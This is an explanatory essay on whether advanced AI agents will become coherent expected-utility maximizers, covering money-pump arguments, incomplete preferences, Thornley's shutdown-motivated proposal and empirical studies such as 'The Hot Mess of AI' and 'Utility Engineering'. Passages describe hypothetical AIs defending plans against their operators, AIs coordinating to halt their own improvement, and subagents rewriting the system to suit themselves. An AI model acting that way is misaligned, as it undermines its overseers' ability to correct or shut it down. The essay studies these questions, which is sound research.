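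John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of Petersen's results that this is the wrong thing to measure. Thornley is interested in gaps for a practical reason: an AI with no preference about when people shut it down might not spend resources protecting or pressing its shutdown button. Wentworth worried that such an AI would pick a plan arbitrarily at the start and then defend it, including against its operators. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this, though he had not yet worked out formally how an agent that met all of them would behave. Wentworth's worry is a good one if the aim is to build an AI that accepts shutdown, but it gives less support to the claim that avoiding losses requires complete preferences.

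### Gains the agent might miss

A capable agent should take free gains as well as avoid losses. Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments on Thornley's post that a strategy can be dominated because it passes up free money, not only because it pays money out. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that has incomplete preferences and isn't dominated. He suspected that the supposed examples were like rocks, which avoid exploitation only by having no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete.

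Wentworth once defended agents with incomplete preferences, such as one that keeps whichever pizza it has, mushroom or anchovy, and never trades it for the other. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he retracted that defense and argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

A hospital scheduling AI illustrates the kind of gain Wentworth had in mind. Suppose it wants patients to wait less and staff to work less, but has no view about how many hours of one are worth an hour of the other. Two kinds of request are equally likely. One saves patients 10 hours of waiting but adds 1 hour of staff work, and the other saves staff 10 hours of work but adds 1 hour of waiting. If the AI accepts only changes that make neither worse, it refuses both, and nobody gains. If it accepts both, patients and staff each gain an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 hours per request.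 The AI therefore has a reason to commit in advance to accepting both, and Wentworth expected such commitments to fill in the missing preferences.

Thornley's rule doesn't solve this problem because it applies only to options the agent has already turned down, and the scheduler hasn't turned anything down when the first request arrives. Petersen proposed a rule that covers missed gains by having the agent compare whole plans. The agent discards any plan that is worse than another by its own preferences, picks from the rest, and avoids switching later to a continuation of a discarded plan. The scheduler would first discard "refuse both" and could then follow "accept both" without deciding what an hour of waiting is worth in general. Petersen proves that agents who choose this way never accept a foreseeable sure loss or miss a foreseeable sure gain, and the proof covers some cases with uncertainty.

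Such agents still have quite orderly preferences. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, showed that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves preferences that can be represented by a set of expected utilities rather than just one. The agent prefers one option to another when every member of the set ranks it higher. The scheduler's set might include one utility function that gives more weight to patients' time and another that gives more weight to staff time.

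How an agent like this should handle risk remains in dispute. Suppose a coin toss has determined which of two boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Each box offers an even chance of the egg or the album, so the left one seems better. Yet however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' actual contents. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must still prefer the left-hand box, against a rival principle that permits either. Banning sure losses doesn't settle the dispute, because taking the right-hand box never leaves the agent with something it likes less. But if the agent took the right-hand box in a hundred such choices, it would end up with about as many eggs and albums as the left-hand boxes would have given it, and $100 less.

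### Trades the agent does not foresee

Thornley made two concessions to commenters, one of which concerned chance. Suppose an agent turns down £10 for a gamble that will probably pay £100, and the gamble pays only £1. Someone then offers the agent £9 in exchange for the £1. The original rule forbids the agent to accept, because £9 is worse than the £10 it turned down. Thornley agreed that refusing the £9 would be foolish and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new in the meantime. Under the revised rule, the agent can take the £9, and it ends up £1 short of the original £10 because of bad luck rather than a fault in its preferences.

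The other concession is more serious. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it happens to take C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, and ends up two pennies poorer than if it had first taken A. Thornley's rule would stop this only by making the agent refuse B, which it prefers to the C it already has. The proof that the rule never goes against the agent's preferences doesn't apply here, because these preferences aren't transitive.

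Thornley answered that an agent that foresaw the trades would recognize the choice between A and C as a choice between A and A minus two pennies, and take A. But he said he had become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume such foresight when predicting real AI systems. He allowed that without foresight, there may be some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive. He did not concede the same about completeness, and the egg example supports him, since an agent there can refuse the second trade without having foreseen it.

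### A penny against a tiny risk

Bales finds a gap in the argument at a different axiom, continuity, which requires that a small enough risk of something bad be worth taking for something better. Nobody has constructed a money pump for this axiom.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B for certain over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Bales assumes that some slightly worse version of A, such as A minus a penny, is still better than B. The agent therefore prefers A minus a penny to any gamble that gives A with some risk of C. It will pay the penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk.

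This isn't a sure loss, though it looks extravagant, because each penny removes a risk and the agent considers that worth the price. Bales calls the agent "quasi-exploited" and doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid this condition. He gives the example of an AI that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler who promised such an AI an infinite benefit for £100 might still fail, since the AI would consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more elsewhere.

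Designers might violate continuity on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over an AI's other tasks, so that no amount of success at a task could compensate for evading it. It also proposes that AI allow for incomplete preferences in people. Someone choosing between two answers they can't compare may choose differently on another day, and a machine that assumes complete preferences will wrongly classify this as irrational. The proposal is theoretical, so it shows why people might want to build such systems but not that anyone can train them.

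Bales suggests that a defender could drop continuity and use a more general mathematical model, though that model might predict very little. Alternatively, the defender could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption without claiming that agents must satisfy it to avoid exploitation.

Bales differs from Thornley on completeness. He suspects that the money pump succeeds in his own setting, though he doesn't argue this in detail. He is asking which model predicts an AI's behaviour, while he takes Thornley to be asking whether the AI will decide by maximizing expected utility. For Bales, a preference is just a disposition to choose one thing when offered two. Thornley's agent, however, may take the egg over the album on one occasion and refuse it on another because of what it gave up earlier. A model that records only choices between pairs leaves out that history, which may be why Bales finds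 the money pump more convincing.

### Where each route could stop

Suppose a company trains the egg-and-album agent and takes a point off its score whenever it ends up with the egg but not the dollar. If the agent accepts each trade half the time, it loses a point in a quarter of its runs. Training will make both trades less likely, because the agent loses the point only when it makes both. If it learns to refuse the second trade whenever it has made the first, it loses no more points, and training on this score no longer pushes it to close the gap.

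This outcome requires memory. An agent that can't remember the first trade can avoid the loss only by always refusing one of the two trades, as it would if it had a preference. Repeating the training with smaller and smaller sums would gradually close the gap. A different score could close it directly. If the company awards 100 points for the egg and 90 for the album, training will favor the egg, because a numerical score ranks the two whether or not the agent does. Selection can therefore lead to complete preferences, but in this case they result from the company's scoring, not from the money pump.

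An agent that examines itself has less reason to become an expected-utility maximizer. It could stop the loss by remembering what it has turned down, which takes some storage, or by settling on a price for the album in eggs and dollars, which would commit it to a comparison it doesn't accept. Thornley told one commenter that people might well get expected-utility maximizers when they try to build the most powerful agent they can. He mainly disputed the idea that a powerful agent that starts out different will later become one. His argument therefore weakens the case based on reflection more than the case based on selection.

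For continuity, selection and reflection could favour opposite outcomes. Suppose an agent pays a penny in every training run to remove a one-in-a-million risk of some disaster. Over 100,000 runs it spends £1,000, and even without the payments there is about a 90% chance that the disaster would never have happened. Training that scores the agent on money would very probably teach it to stop paying. If the agent reviewed its own preferences, it would find nothing to correct, because it thinks the penny is well spent.

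## Whether an incoherent agent would repair itself

Some incoherent agents lose money and could stop losing it by changing their preferences. For reflection to make such an agent coherent, the agent has to want to change its preferences and find a change that looks like an improvement by its present standards.

### Being exploitable and wanting to change

In 2008 Omohundro predicted that a system able to improve itself would want to state its goals explicitly, as a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of his thesis about AI drives. It accepts the weak version, that an AI of ordinary design could develop such drives, because every step in Omohundro's story makes the system better at achieving its original goal. The strong version, which a forecast needs, is that such an AI very probably would develop them.

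The review overstates the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which does not prove that every incoherent agent is exploitable. The review's objection would hold even if the theorem did prove this, because an exploitable agent may lose very little money in practice. People fall for marketing gimmicks and extended warranties, but they seldom fall for the same blatant trick repeatedly. An AI that had reduced its losses to this level would have only a weak reason to remove the rest. A system that isn't yet an expected-utility maximizer need not find every avoidable loss intolerable, as a maximizer would.

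Bales gives a further reason to expect small losses. An exploiter has to know about the faulty preference, want to take advantage of it, and have the means. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. He allows that AI systems might be more exposed than people in one respect, since an adversary could get hold of their source code.

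Becoming a maximizer also has risks. *AI prediction case study 5* says maximizers tend to be "totalitarian", because they sacrifice anything outside the utility function for the smallest gain within it. Suppose a hospital AI has always let families visit late, from a habit it has never examined. It then writes itself a utility function that counts survival and waiting times but omits visits. If banning late visits saves ten minutes of nursing time a day, the new version will ban them. Omohundro wanted systems to write down their goals to protect them, but this AI loses the goal it left out. An AI that understands itself poorly might foresee that it would forget something, without knowing what, and decide to stay as it is.

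The benefits are also incomplete, since no real system can calculate the expected utility of every action. And a group of agents might agree to give up some individual rationality to hold the group together. The review concludes that Omohundro's argument needs the extra premise that the gain from being harder to exploit outweighs the dangers of becoming a maximizer. That premise is most plausible in a competitive environment, where rivals are likely to find and use any weakness.

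The review tests the strong version against human beings, some of whom avoid becoming more rational. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan, and other people give up some of their mental ability for pleasure. A commenter replied that Omohundro treats rationality as a means to other things. People who spend their wages on a trip to Tahiti don't refute the claim that people earn money in order to buy what they want. This reply answers the example of pleasure, but it also implies that an agent will pursue rationality only when the gain is worth what it gives up. The missing premise concerns that trade-off, so the objection still counts against expecting full coherence.

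### Removing one waste at a time

A defender of the coherence argument doesn't need to assume that an agent wants to be coherent in general. Grace's assistant program spends $1 a week on morning gym classes that its user can't attend, and it already prefers money to nothing. That preference gives it enough reason to change how it buys memberships, even if it has never considered a coherence axiom.

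Repairs of this kind may remove most of the waste while leaving most of the incoherence. Suppose the assistant has ten other inconsistencies that waste $2 a year each, and that finding and fixing each one costs $10. If it counts only the next year's savings, it will fix the gym purchases, which waste $52 a year, and leave the rest. That eliminates 72% of the waste but fixes only one of its eleven inconsistencies.

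Omohundro could answer that repairs become affordable as a system gains resources. If each repair cost $1, the assistant would fix all eleven. But this depends on the system being able to find and change its own preferences easily, which extra computing power doesn't guarantee.

### Which preference should go

The gym purchases are easy to correct because the assistant wants nothing that the wasted dollar buys, whereas an agent with circular preferences wants every step around the circle. The taxi agent in Bales's case prefers San Jose (A) to San Francisco (B), B to Berkeley (C), and C to A. When it designed a coherent successor, it reversed its preference for C over A, but that is only one way to break the circle.

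A successor with transitive preferences can't keep all three, because preferring A to B and B to C would require it to prefer A to C. There are six ways to rank three cities without ties. Three of them reverse one of the original agent's preferences, and the other three reverse two. These are the repairs that reverse only one:

| Successor's ranking, best first | Preference it reverses | Trip it will pay for that the original thinks harmful |
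|---|---|---|
| San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley (A, B, C) | Berkeley over San Jose | Berkeley to San Jose |
| San Francisco, Berkeley, San Jose (B, C, A) | San Jose over San Francisco | San Jose to San Francisco |
| Berkeley, San Jose, San Francisco (C, A, B) | San Francisco over Berkeley | San Francisco to Berkeley |

The original agent's preferences give it no reason to choose one of these over the others. If we relabel the cities so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, the agent has the same set of three preferences as before, but each ranking in the table turns into another one. Any rule that picked a repair from these preferences alone would therefore have to pick all three.

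Letting the agent compare the finished successors doesn't help either. Suppose it judges each successor by the city where that successor would settle. It prefers the San Jose successor to the San Francisco one, the San Francisco one to the Berkeley one, and the Berkeley one to the San Jose one. Its preferences about repairs are then circular too, and a consultant who charged a penny for each redesign could take its money in the same way as the taxi firm. An agent with present bias avoids this problem, because on any one day it ranks all its options consistently and can keep that day's ranking.

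The agent could avoid reversing any preference by making its successor indifferent between the three cities. That successor would never pay for a harmful trip. But it would move from San Jose to San Francisco for a penny, although the original agent would have paid $50 to travel the other way.

Information beyond the three rankings could help the agent choose which preference to reverse. If it would pay $50 for two of the trips but only $5 for the third, reversing the $5 preference looks least harmful. It might also reverse whichever preference it expects to use least. Grace says that the right way to correct incoherent preferences is not obviously well defined, and may not exist, so what the agent does will depend on its design. If so, an observer who knows only that an agent will become coherent can't predict which preferences it will end up with. Grace doubts that an incoherent creature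 should want to reform by its own standards, but she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

The agent might also put off the decision. Some forecasters have imagined an AI with conflicting motives that builds a successor only to protect it and gather resources while the original AI works out what it wants. Building a successor with a clear task leaves the original's motives as conflicted as before.

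The agent may still accept a repair, since it may take a small loss to stop a larger one. Suppose it goes round the circle once a week for ten weeks, at a cost of $1,500, and ends up in Berkeley. A successor with the ranking in the top row of the table would spend $100 on two rides and stay in San Jose. If the original would pay at most $100 to be in Berkeley instead, then by its own standards it loses at most $200 with the repair and $1,500 without it. An agent that can make this comparison has a good reason to accept the repair. Bales's case therefore shows that every way of breaking the circle with a strict ranking involves some loss by the agent's own standards, but not that the loss is too large to accept.

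An agent that cares only about its own location wouldn't mind its successor's trips, but it would also have little reason to make the successor coherent. If it rewrites itself instead, it bears the consequences either way, because it will be in San Jose itself.

### Changing how it chooses

An agent that can foresee ten weeks of taxi fares might stop paying them without changing any preference. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty discusses the "foresight response" to money-pump arguments: the agent may see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade. He offers a modified money pump to get around this response, as Gustafsson does in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

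Dougherty and Gustafsson want to show that circular preferences are irrational. Even if they succeed, an agent that wants to stop losing money can ask whether to change its preferences or its way of deciding. Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues that the default response to the money pump should be to condemn the agent's way of deciding rather than its preferences.

Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences shows how this could work. The rule forbids an agent to take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose the taxi agent adopts this rule and starts in Berkeley. It pays $50 to go to San Francisco, turning down Berkeley. When a driver offers to take it to San Jose, it refuses, because it likes San Jose less than Berkeley. It stays in San Francisco, having paid for one ride that it considers worth the fare.

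The agent still prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so the rule makes it refuse a trip that it wants. A cleverer sequence of offers might still exploit it. But it has stopped paying to travel in a circle, even though its preferences would be as circular as ever if someone offered it a fresh choice between any two cities. This is a serious problem for the reflection route, because an agent can notice a loss, dislike it and prevent it without becoming an expected-utility maximizer.

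### Fear of an improved version

Omohundro's argument starts from the claim that any AI will want to improve itself. Salib disputes this by applying the usual argument for AI risk to the AI's own decision. That argument holds that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, that most goals give such a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and that it is hard to build a system that has the goal its builder intended. None of these premises requires the builder to be human, so an AI considering whether to create a more capable version of itself faces the same danger as its developers did.

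The AI might try to avoid this danger by copying its goal into the new version. Salib uses the example of an AI that makes paper clips to explain why this is difficult. If the AI's objective gives it credit only for clips it makes itself, a copy of that objective will give the new version credit only for clips the new version makes. The original will then have to compete with a stronger AI for the same steel.

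The AI could instead give both versions the same objective, so that they always receive the same score. Salib replies that the AI may not value what the objective rewards. Suppose it earned its rewards in training by bending metal into clips, and came to value bending metal. A better version might find that casting clips is more efficient, and come to value casting. Casting would count as progress under the shared objective, but an AI that values bending would consider it a waste of metal.

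Salib cites a similar experiment, in which researchers trained an AI in a virtual environment where it needed keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. There were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. An AI with learned goals like these can't simply copy them into a successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

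If an AI understands the danger of improving itself before it knows how to align an improved version, it will stop until it has solved alignment, but it has no need to stop if it solves alignment first. Salib thinks understanding the danger is much easier, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. They might cooperate to hold progress back, for example by showing one another their code to prove what they intend to do.

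His evidence about AI systems is that GPT-4, released in 2023, could readily explain the danger when asked. That doesn't show that a system would take the danger into account when it could gain by ignoring it.

Readers of Salib's argument point out that people improve themselves through practice and medication without much fear of who they will become. An AI could likewise start with faster hardware or an attached calculator and use what it learned to make larger changes safely. It could also run extra copies of itself that shut down after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, though he thinks a large increase in speed might still change a system's priorities. Keeping a backup offers limited protection, because a version whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals and so wouldn't restore the old ones. A backup is more useful if the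 old version keeps running and decides whether to accept the new one.

These replies work better for small repairs to preferences than for large gains in ability. Reversing one preference between two cities doesn't make an agent more powerful, and the agent could test an altered copy by offering it the three choices. If it can edit that preference without changing others, it has little to fear from the repair. But a system that can change its preferences only by retraining itself might also alter ones it meant to keep, and it couldn't check by reading the result. Salib's argument therefore still holds for systems that can't read their own preferences, such as large language models.

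An agent with circular preferences has an additional problem that solving alignment would not remove. The preferences of a successor that shared all of them would also be circular, so no coherent successor can share them all.

### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

An AI that did want to improve might do better to improve something other than its coherence. Sceptics in online discussions of AI risk have compared what people do to become capable with what they do to become coherent. They call a person coherent who has no conflicting drives and always acts for the same purposes, which is a looser sense than conforming to the axioms.

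People who want to become more capable try to earn money, befriend the powerful or take courses. Those who want to become coherent in the looser sense might go for a long walk to think about what they have really wanted over the years, or try something very different to see whether they like it. These activities have little in common, because becoming capable mostly requires knowledge of the world, while becoming coherent requires people to understand and change themselves. The activities also compete for time, and some people spend their whole lives looking for complete inner harmony and accomplish little else.

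Bales describes a similar trade-off for the stricter sense of coherence. The effort of making an AI satisfy the axioms could instead go into improving its reasoning about financial markets, where better-informed traders might take its money even if it were fully coherent. Suppose an AI loses $200 a month through inconsistent preferences and $5,000 a month to better-informed traders. If it could use a month's spare computing time either to eliminate the first loss or to cut the second by a tenth, studying the market would save it $500 a month instead of $200.

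Defenders answer that coherence mostly requires an agent to avoid any action that would give it less of everything it wants than another available action would. The agent can still want many different things, including enough leisure to avoid burning out. On this view, the long walks are irrelevant, because people who are good at getting things done already act coherently most of the time, especially when they pursue something well defined such as making money.

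This is a good reply about sure losses, and it considerably weakens the comparison, but it works best within a single project. Someone can run a company for thirty years without paying twice for the same thing and still be torn the whole time between the company and their family. Success at work gives them much more reason to correct wasteful habits there than to settle how much an evening at home is worth.

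Some defenders expect the conflict to resolve itself, because the parts of a mind that plan for the long term will gradually bring the others under control. The sceptics reply that a mind's surroundings and the data it learns from usually shape it more than its own plans do. The surroundings might reward quick results, for example, or other people might distrust anyone who pursued a distant goal without fixed principles. For most AI systems, developers choose the data and decide which behaviour to reward.

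## Whether training removes incoherence

Training tends to remove an incoherence that makes a system worse at something its developers measure. Bales accepts that this puts some pressure on AI to be coherent, but he argues that complete immunity to exploitation is less beneficial than it seems, and that its drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits.

### What immunity to exploitation is worth

A money pump takes money from an AI with circular preferences only if someone operates it. Even then, making the AI's preferences coherent gives limited protection, because swindlers and bullies can take money from a coherent agent too. Suppose a dishonest supplier could take £1,000 a year from a purchasing AI by leading it round a circle of trades, or £900 by lying about the quality of the goods. If the developers remove the circular preferences and the supplier starts lying instead, the loss falls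 by only £100 a year.

Bales also gives reasons against removing incoherence. The effort could have improved the system in some other way, and an AI may have trouble with a coherent successor that wants different things. Coherence also takes computation, and as Omohundro acknowledged, exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Bales reports an argument that even behaving as if one had done the calculation is impossible, because an agent that always chose correctly would somehow have solved a problem that no feasible computation can solve.

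Bales doesn't think this settles the matter. An agent can use a coarser description of the world, though it will miss some differences that matter, or it can use shortcuts that come close to the best choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that maximizing expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources. It also cites economic research on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory. Competition could limit what an exploiter can charge. If one trader earns a penny each time an agent swaps its fruit, other traders can offer the same swaps for less, until the agent pays almost nothing to cycle through the same fruit.

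Bales's company boards, mentioned earlier, are some evidence that incoherence can survive competition. Suppose three board members have to choose between three sites for a factory:

- Alice ranks them Z, X, Y.
- Bob ranks them X, Y, Z.
- Carol ranks them Y, Z, X.

Suppose each of the three members of a company's board has a transitive ranking of X, Y and Z, but two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular. Because many companies run this way do well, Bales infers that circular preferences rarely cause serious trouble, or that majority voting has advantages that make up for it. Democracies can have a similar problem when one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X.

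Bales himself calls these arguments "handwavey". A board that has chosen a site and started building rarely reconsiders the choice, so its circular preferences may never lead to circular behaviour. The example shows that competition can leave incoherent preferences in place, but not that companies can survive large, repeated losses from them.

Bales also considers whether making a system more intelligent could make it less coherent. People violate the axioms, while many other animals at least roughly satisfy them. One possible reason is that an intelligent agent draws finer distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options contain 120 sets of three whose preferences could be circular, and a hundred options contain 161,700. A commenter on the forum post *contra strong coherence* suggests that human biases happened to suit our ancestors' environment, and that our species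 has since overcome them in various ways while developing culture and industry. If so, selection left the biases in place, and something closer to reflection later removed some of them.

### Faults that strong training could leave behind

The Arbital summary of Yudkowsky's thesis covers only coherence violations simple enough for people to predict, and it assumes the strong and general optimization described earlier. People have since described several ways an advanced agent might fall outside the thesis.

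Bales also points out that an agent may behave incoherently in a situation that differs greatly from its training. But if the training is broad enough, the agent might become an explicit expected-utility maximizer and remain one in any environment. It would then behave coherently even in an unfamiliar environment, though people might find it very hard to predict what it would maximize there.

Developers may also decide that coherence takes too much computing. Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, suggested that optimizing AI systems to use few computing resources could keep them safe. Suppose checking each purchase for inconsistency costs 2p and saves 1p on average. A company that counts the cost of computing will leave the check out. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the check costs 0.2p and is worth making. The system would then stay incoherent only if everyone kept treating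 computing as expensive for the sake of safety, and the first company to stop would gain an advantage.

Developers may sometimes want the incoherence. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, proposed that an AI unsure which moral theory is right could assign each decision at random to a subagent, a part of the system representing one theory. One subagent might spend money to move a hospital's beds to the ward where they save the most lives, and the next day another might spend more money to move them back to the patients who were promised them. The developers could accept this waste because they know of no acceptable way to settle the moral question.

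The subagents might not accept this arrangement, however. One of them could use its turn to rewrite the whole system to suit itself, or several could agree to merge. Developers who use selection to preserve the incoherence therefore also have to prevent the system from reflecting and changing itself to remove it.

Rare faults can survive even when nobody wants them. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that a highly successful agent can still have weaknesses that lead to obviously bad decisions. Casper defines an Achilles heel as a weakness that design or training can introduce, that persists over time, and that causes failures in unusual situations but does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

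One of the dilemmas Casper surveys is a game with two boxes and a predictor that has read the agent's source code. Before each round, the predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. The agent judges each choice only by what that choice would cause, and it treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. If its credence that the predictor expected box A is *p*, then

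EU(A) = −1 × *p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3 − 4*p*

EU(B) = 3 × *p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

These average $1 whatever *p* is, so at least one box always looks worth $1 or more. The agent agrees to play, the predictor is right, and the agent loses $1. This can repeat round after round.

Ordinary training would probably never correct this, because ordinary tasks don't include anyone who can predict the agent so well. The agent mistakenly ignores what its choice reveals about the prediction, but by its own calculation it maximizes expected utility throughout, so satisfying the axioms would not prevent this sure loss.

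Casper also counts a willingness to let people switch the system off as an Achilles heel, since an interruption usually works against the system's current goals. Some of these weaknesses might therefore be useful to people. The paper surveys thought experiments and does not test any trained system, so it supports only a claim about what is possible. Casper says one could refute the hypothesis by showing that systems at or above human ability could rarely or never be built with such faults.

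There is still pressure towards approximate coherence in common situations, as Bales accepts. An AI that works among people will meet human exploiters more often than perfect predictors, and a developer can make it resist the tricks people know without solving every possible decision problem. Bales notes that restricting the range of situations also reduces the computation required. This may be all a defender of the coherence argument needs, because people can't rely on incoherence to control an AI that rarely makes exploitable choices in its dealings with them. But a claim limited to common situations is much less useful for predicting what an AI will do in situations unlike any it has met.

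### A survey of intelligence and coherence

These arguments don't settle how much incoherence training removes in practice. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried informally to test whether more intelligent entities are more coherent. He recruited 14 colleagues who had or were working towards a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and institutions. Without knowing his hypothesis, five raters then sorted the entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence.

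He asked the second group about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. The raters also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

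The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Critics have noted that the question combines more than one idea. For example, Google may pursue a single purpose less closely than it did when it had ten employees, but it can achieve far more. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that people may call an intelligent creature incoherent because they don't understand its plans. Jakub, in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, thinks the survey is too weak to support its conclusion and prefers to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

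Sohl-Dickstein also allows that an entity could become more effective while becoming less coherent. He treats effectiveness as roughly the product of an entity's capability and the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability doubles while that share falls from 80% to 60%, effectiveness rises by half.

The survey records people's impressions, so it can't show whether any entity satisfies the axioms. Sohl-Dickstein connects its results to both selection and reflection. He suggests that living creatures may seem more coherent than AI models because evolution keeps extra intelligence only when it improves fitness. He also warns that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves coherent, which would reverse the trend, so he would treat it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

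He gives a further reason not to expect training to produce coherence automatically. Developers often use a model for tasks unlike those it trained on. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't have a single fixed objective, because the system learns partly from data that an earlier version of it produced, and several changing models may train one another.

### Random and systematic errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked each model the same question at least 30 times and separated its errors into two parts:

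Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

Their coding test shows how this works. An agent tries to fix a real software problem, and a set of automatic tests checks its code. If the agent passes a test with probability *p*, the expected squared error on that test is 1 − *p*, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Here are three imaginary agents that face two tests:

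| Pass rate on each test | Total error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The agents in the top two rows pass the same number of tests on average, but one always fails the same test and the other fails unpredictably. The agent in the bottom row makes far fewer errors than either but has the highest error-incoherence, because almost all of its errors are random.

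Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were less consistent on questions that they reasoned about for longer. Since harder questions usually take longer, they also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably less consistent (top two rows of the table).

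On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were just as inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Combining several answers and letting a model reason for longer both made errors more consistent. Inconsistency is therefore associated with answers that happen to run long, but giving a model more time to reason doesn't necessarily cause it.

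The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the share of error that is random can't support this conclusion. It gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶. More than 99% of that model's error is random, but this doesn't show whether it coherently pursues goals that conflict with ours. By the same measure, a rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent. The critique adds that the paper basically assumes away AI systems that deliberately deceive people.

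The objection is strong against any conclusion that depends on how the measure changes with ability. It does less to weaken the comparison of long and short answers, where accuracy hardly differed. Even there, variation between runs doesn't show that any single run lacks direction. Some people who discuss AI risk think a language model is more likely to be coherent within one run than across all its runs. For example, a hospital AI might misunderstand its instructions in a different way each morning and pursue that misunderstanding skilfully all day. Its errors would have high variance, and each could do serious harm.

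In its summary of the paper, Anthropic describes incoherence as self-undermining behaviour that serves no consistent objective. The experiments measure something narrower, which is relevant to reliability but not to the axioms. If the taxi agent pays for the same three rides on every run, its error-incoherence is 0 even though its preferences are circular. An agent that is indifferent between two cities and picks one at random may have a high error-incoherence without violating any axiom.

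### Whether models rank outcomes consistently

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came much closer to testing the axioms. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states the models would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would seem to have no preference.

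To turn the answers into utilities, the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to estimate it, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

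Larger models fitted this description better, and their preferences contained fewer circles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circle. A model that answered at random would produce a circle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The low rate is strong evidence that the preferences are ordered, but not that they are completely transitive. There are about 20.7 million sets of three among 500 outcomes, so a rate just under 1% would still allow roughly 200,000 circles.

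The evidence about completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers, which they interpret as a form of emerging completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes satisfies the completeness axiom, so completeness doesn't require decisiveness. A model that must answer "A" or "B" also can't report that it is unable to compare the two. Adding a dollar to one option to see whether the choice changes, as in the egg-and-album example, would distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

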